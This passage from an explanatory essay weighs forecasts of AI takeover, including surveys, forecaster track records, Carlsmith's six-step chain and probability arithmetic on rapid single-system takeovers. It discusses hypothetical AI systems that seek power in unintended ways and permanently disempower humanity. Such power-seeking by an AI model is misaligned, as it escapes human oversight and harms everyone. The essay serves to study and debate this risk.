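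These forecasts are not independent. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that the forecasters belong to a small community, and that Christiano is married to Ajeya Cotra of METR. Christiano and the AI Futures Project both changed their views partly because of METR's report, so a mistake in it would affect both. Even within this community, according to Mother Jones, most people think extreme risks are more likely to be a few years away than a few months.

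### Surveys and sceptics

Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed a much wider group of 2,778 researchers in late 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). They asked some of them about an argument for an intelligence explosion, which holds that once AI does nearly all research and development, a feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. Slightly more than half gave the argument at least about an even chance of being broadly correct. The question did not mention a takeover, and the answers are now mostly of historical interest because they predate reasoning models and coding agents.

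The Forecasting Research Institute's more recent Longitudinal Expert AI Panel began publishing results in 2025. The average expert gave a 23 per cent chance to a "rapid" scenario for 2030, in which AI could outcompete any human software engineer and independently develop new cancer treatments. "Rapid" describes how capable AI would be by 2030, whether it reached that level steadily over five years or suddenly in the last one.

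The same institute has published the most careful sceptical estimates. In 2022 it brought together 89 superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting events such as elections and wars, and 80 experts on various dangers to humanity. They spent months making forecasts and trying to change each other's minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues reported in *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023) that the superforecasters' median chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38 per cent, compared with 3 per cent for the AI experts. AI could take over without causing extinction, so both figures would probably have been higher for takeover.

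In a follow-up study by the institute, 11 people who were worried about AI spent weeks discussing their disagreement with 11 who were not. The groups ended very far apart, with the worried group giving a median probability of 20 per cent for an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 and the sceptics 0.12 per cent.

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) looked for the source of such disagreements by using language models to break the arguments of guests interviewed on the Lex Fridman podcast into premises. Optimists and pessimists about existential risk disagreed mostly about what will happen and what causes what, and rarely about present facts. New evidence could in principle settle their disagreements about predictions and causes.

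Prakash Narayanan, a commentator, is at the far end of the range, with a "literally zero" chance of doom by 2050. According to Shapira, in *There's ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*, he gives this estimate despite expecting recursive self-improvement within a year. He argues that AI has many players, and that competition among them will stop any one system from taking control of the future. That is a reasonable argument against a takeover by one system, but his zero also covers a takeover by several systems, which the argument doesn't rule out. A probability of exactly zero also commits him to keeping that estimate whatever evidence appears.

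### How good have the forecasters been?

Most forecasters have recently underestimated how fast AI would progress. Christiano said his most obvious mistake was expecting AI to move far more slowly than it did. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, and METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration.

The superforecasters did worse than the experts. In 2022 they gave a 2.3 per cent chance that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while the experts gave 8.6 per cent. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The experts on the newer panel gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. That happened the year after the panel started. In Grace's 2022 survey, researchers gave machines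 an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2060. In the 2023 survey, that date moved to 2047.

Kokotajlo has a better record than most forecasters. In 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he predicted American export controls on AI chips and $100 million training runs. But his dates for the most important events have moved back and forth. By the time *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, his median for the intelligence explosion had slipped to 2028, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. The story kept 2027 because he still considered it the single most likely year.

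In December 2025, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model had. Three months later, the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for that milestone had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group's next update (2026) changed little. METR then published its report, and test scores accelerated in a way that Kokotajlo had thought only about 4 per cent likely.

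Part of this movement was a misunderstanding, because journalists compared the group's old "most likely year" with its new medians, which are usually later. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) complained of substantial errors in this coverage in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. But Lifland's three-year shift in November was real, and it shows how much one report can change these forecasts. The project's forecasters also disagreed from the start. FutureSearch (2025), which co-wrote the *AI 2027* forecast of when AI would become superhuman at coding, expected this to take about three times as long as the others did.

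Some forecasts have been too early. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, and Yudkowsky's early calculation pointed to 2021. In March 2025, Anthropic predicted that AI would match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027, as Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* recounts. By December 2026, the prediction looked right for mathematics, but the best agents still failed at more than half of ordinary freelance projects.

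Forecasters who expected fast progress deserve more trust about capabilities than those who did not, but it is less clear that they deserve more trust about takeover. The Forecasting Research Institute checked its 2022 tournament and found no clear link between participants' short-term accuracy and how worried they were about extinction. Takeover forecasts are also very hard to test. If 2027 passes without a takeover, the evidence will favour a forecast of 1 per cent over one of 10 per cent by a ratio of only 0.99 to 0.90.

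### Multiplying the steps

The arguments that Koçak and colleagues extracted typically had between four and seven premises, with a median of five. If a conclusion needs five premises to be true, and each has a 50 per cent chance given that the earlier ones are true, the chance of all five is 0.5⁵, or about 3 per cent. At 90 per cent each, it is about 59 per cent. Two people who differ by 40 percentage points on each premise can therefore differ 19-fold on the chance of all five.

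The best-known calculation of this kind for AI is by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, released in 2021, he broke the path to an existential catastrophe by 2070 into six steps.

| Step | Chance, given the earlier steps | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| People can build and afford AI that is highly capable, makes plans and understands its situation | 65% | 65% |
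| People have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build such AI without a tendency to seek power than to build a version that has this tendency but still looks attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some of these systems seek power in ways nobody intended, and do over a trillion dollars of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
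| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

In 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall probability from about 5 per cent to more than 10. Small changes to his original estimates can produce a shift that large. Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five steps raises the overall probability to 12 per cent, and subtracting ten lowers it to 1.8 per cent. Hardly anyone could justify choosing 40 rather than 50 per cent on questions like these, so the result is uncertain by at least a factor of two in either direction.

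By late 2026 the first two steps looked nearly certain, since companies were selling very capable agents and spending heavily to improve them. If both are certain and the other four probabilities stay the same, the combined probability is about 10 per cent.

The catastrophe whose probability Carlsmith estimates could involve many AI systems and take decades, so his total covers a much broader event than a rapid takeover by one system.

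### Why long chains can give too low a number

In 2015 the American forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. At 50 per cent for each stage, his chance of surviving all six was about 2 per cent. Trump won, and Yudkowsky later used the forecast as an example of what he called the multiple-stage fallacy. A candidate who survives three stages has shown he is stronger than people thought, so his chance at the fourth should be higher than it looked at the start.

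The same thing happens if several steps of an AI takeover share a common cause. Suppose AI research is equally likely to be easy or hard to automate. Suppose also that five conditions each have a 50 per cent chance overall, but are more likely to hold if automation is easy.

| Chance of each condition in the easy world | Chance of each in the hard world | Chance that all five hold |
|---|---|---|
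| 50% | 50% | 3% |
| 60% | 40% | 4% |
| 80% | 20% | 16% |
| 90% | 10% | 30% |

The difference between these rows is hard to notice when looking at one condition at a time, yet the total rises almost tenfold. Carlsmith's method avoids this problem in principle, because he estimated each step assuming the earlier ones had happened. In practice, people may still choose figures that are too low, because it is hard to fully imagine that several surprising things have already happened.

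Correlation can also lower the probability that two conditions both hold. If each has a 50 per cent chance and they are independent, the probability of both is 25 per cent. If the second has only a 20 per cent chance when the first holds, the probability of both falls to 10 per cent. A rapid takeover attempt may be less likely to succeed than a slow one, because it leaves the AI system little time to prepare.

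A single chain also leaves out other routes to the same outcome. In the podcast interviews, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy used one long chain to argue that nobody can guarantee permanent control of superintelligence. The AI pioneer Yann LeCun gave three separate arguments that the catastrophic risks are manageable, so refuting one would leave two. Routes to disaster can add up in the same way. If three independent routes each have a 5 per cent chance, the chance that at least one occurs is about 14 per cent.

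But this only supports the single-system scenario if the other routes also end in a rapid takeover by one system. In his introduction to Fist and Khan's essay, for example, Noah Smith sees a substantial chance that viruses designed by AI will kill most people within a decade or two. He thinks it may hardly matter whether a lone person, a cult or an AI agent releases them. Including his forecast would therefore greatly raise an estimate of the total risk from AI but barely change an estimate of the risk of this kind of takeover.

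### Why detailed stories can make the number too high

Adding details to a story makes it less likely, even as it becomes more vivid. If ten independent details each have an 80 per cent chance of coming true, the chance that all ten do is only about 11 per cent. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations completely the following year. They asked another group how likely a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by such a break was. The second group gave a probability more than three times as high, although a break with an invasion cannot be more likely than a break with or without one.

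Something similar seems to have happened in Grace's survey. Researchers gave a median chance of 5 per cent that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power. Those asked about the same outcome arising because people could not control AI gave a median of 10 per cent. The second scenario is one way the first could happen, so it can't be more likely. Different people answered the two questions, but the most likely explanation is that naming a cause made the outcome easier to imagine.

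A detailed story can be a useful example of a broader possibility even if the story itself is unlikely. Yudkowsky and Soares's story about Sable has a low probability, for instance, but we can infer little from that about the chance that some AI will take over. Details matter more when the forecast requires them. The requirements for a rapid takeover by a single system include that it happen within one year and that only one system do it, and each of these excludes part of the broader risk.

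### How much of the risk is rapid and comes from one system?

Few forecasters separate the speed of a takeover from its likelihood, and even fewer say how many systems would be involved. Scott Alexander comes closest to forecasting the speed in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, where he defines a point of no return, after which people would have no plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate them. He gives a 25 per cent chance that this point will come within three years of AI that can do 90 per cent of knowledge work, and a 50 per cent chance within ten years.

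The chance that it comes within one year must be lower than 25 per cent. The chance is probably lower still if the year starts when AI does AI research without people, because that could happen before AI can do most office jobs. Alexander calls his figures a hand-wavy attempt to combine several other guesses. Greenblatt and the AI Futures Project expect a faster transition than this, so 15 and 40 per cent are reasonable low and high values to try.

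A rapid transition is also more dangerous than a slow one, because people have less time to find and fix problems. If it makes a takeover three times as likely, and 15 per cent of transitions are rapid, then rapid transitions account for about 35 per cent of takeovers (3 × 0.15 ÷ (3 × 0.15 + 0.85)).

The share that involves only one system is harder to estimate. A company that automates its research would run huge numbers of copies of its best model, which makes a takeover by a single system more likely. But its rivals may be close behind, and systems from different companies might act together. The table uses shares of one in five and one in two.

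| Transitions that are rapid | Takeovers that are rapid | Rapid and single, if 1 in 5 involves one system | Rapid and single, if 1 in 2 does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 35% | 7% | 17% |
| 40% | 67% | 13% | 33% |

On these assumptions, a rapid takeover by a single system accounts for between about a fifteenth and a third of all takeover risk. Christiano's estimate of about 50 per cent would then imply a roughly 3 to 17 per cent chance of this kind of takeover. The upper part of that range fits his estimate better because he was imagining development at full speed. A 10 per cent chance of any takeover, close to Carlsmith's revised figure, would imply about 0.7 to 3 per cent.
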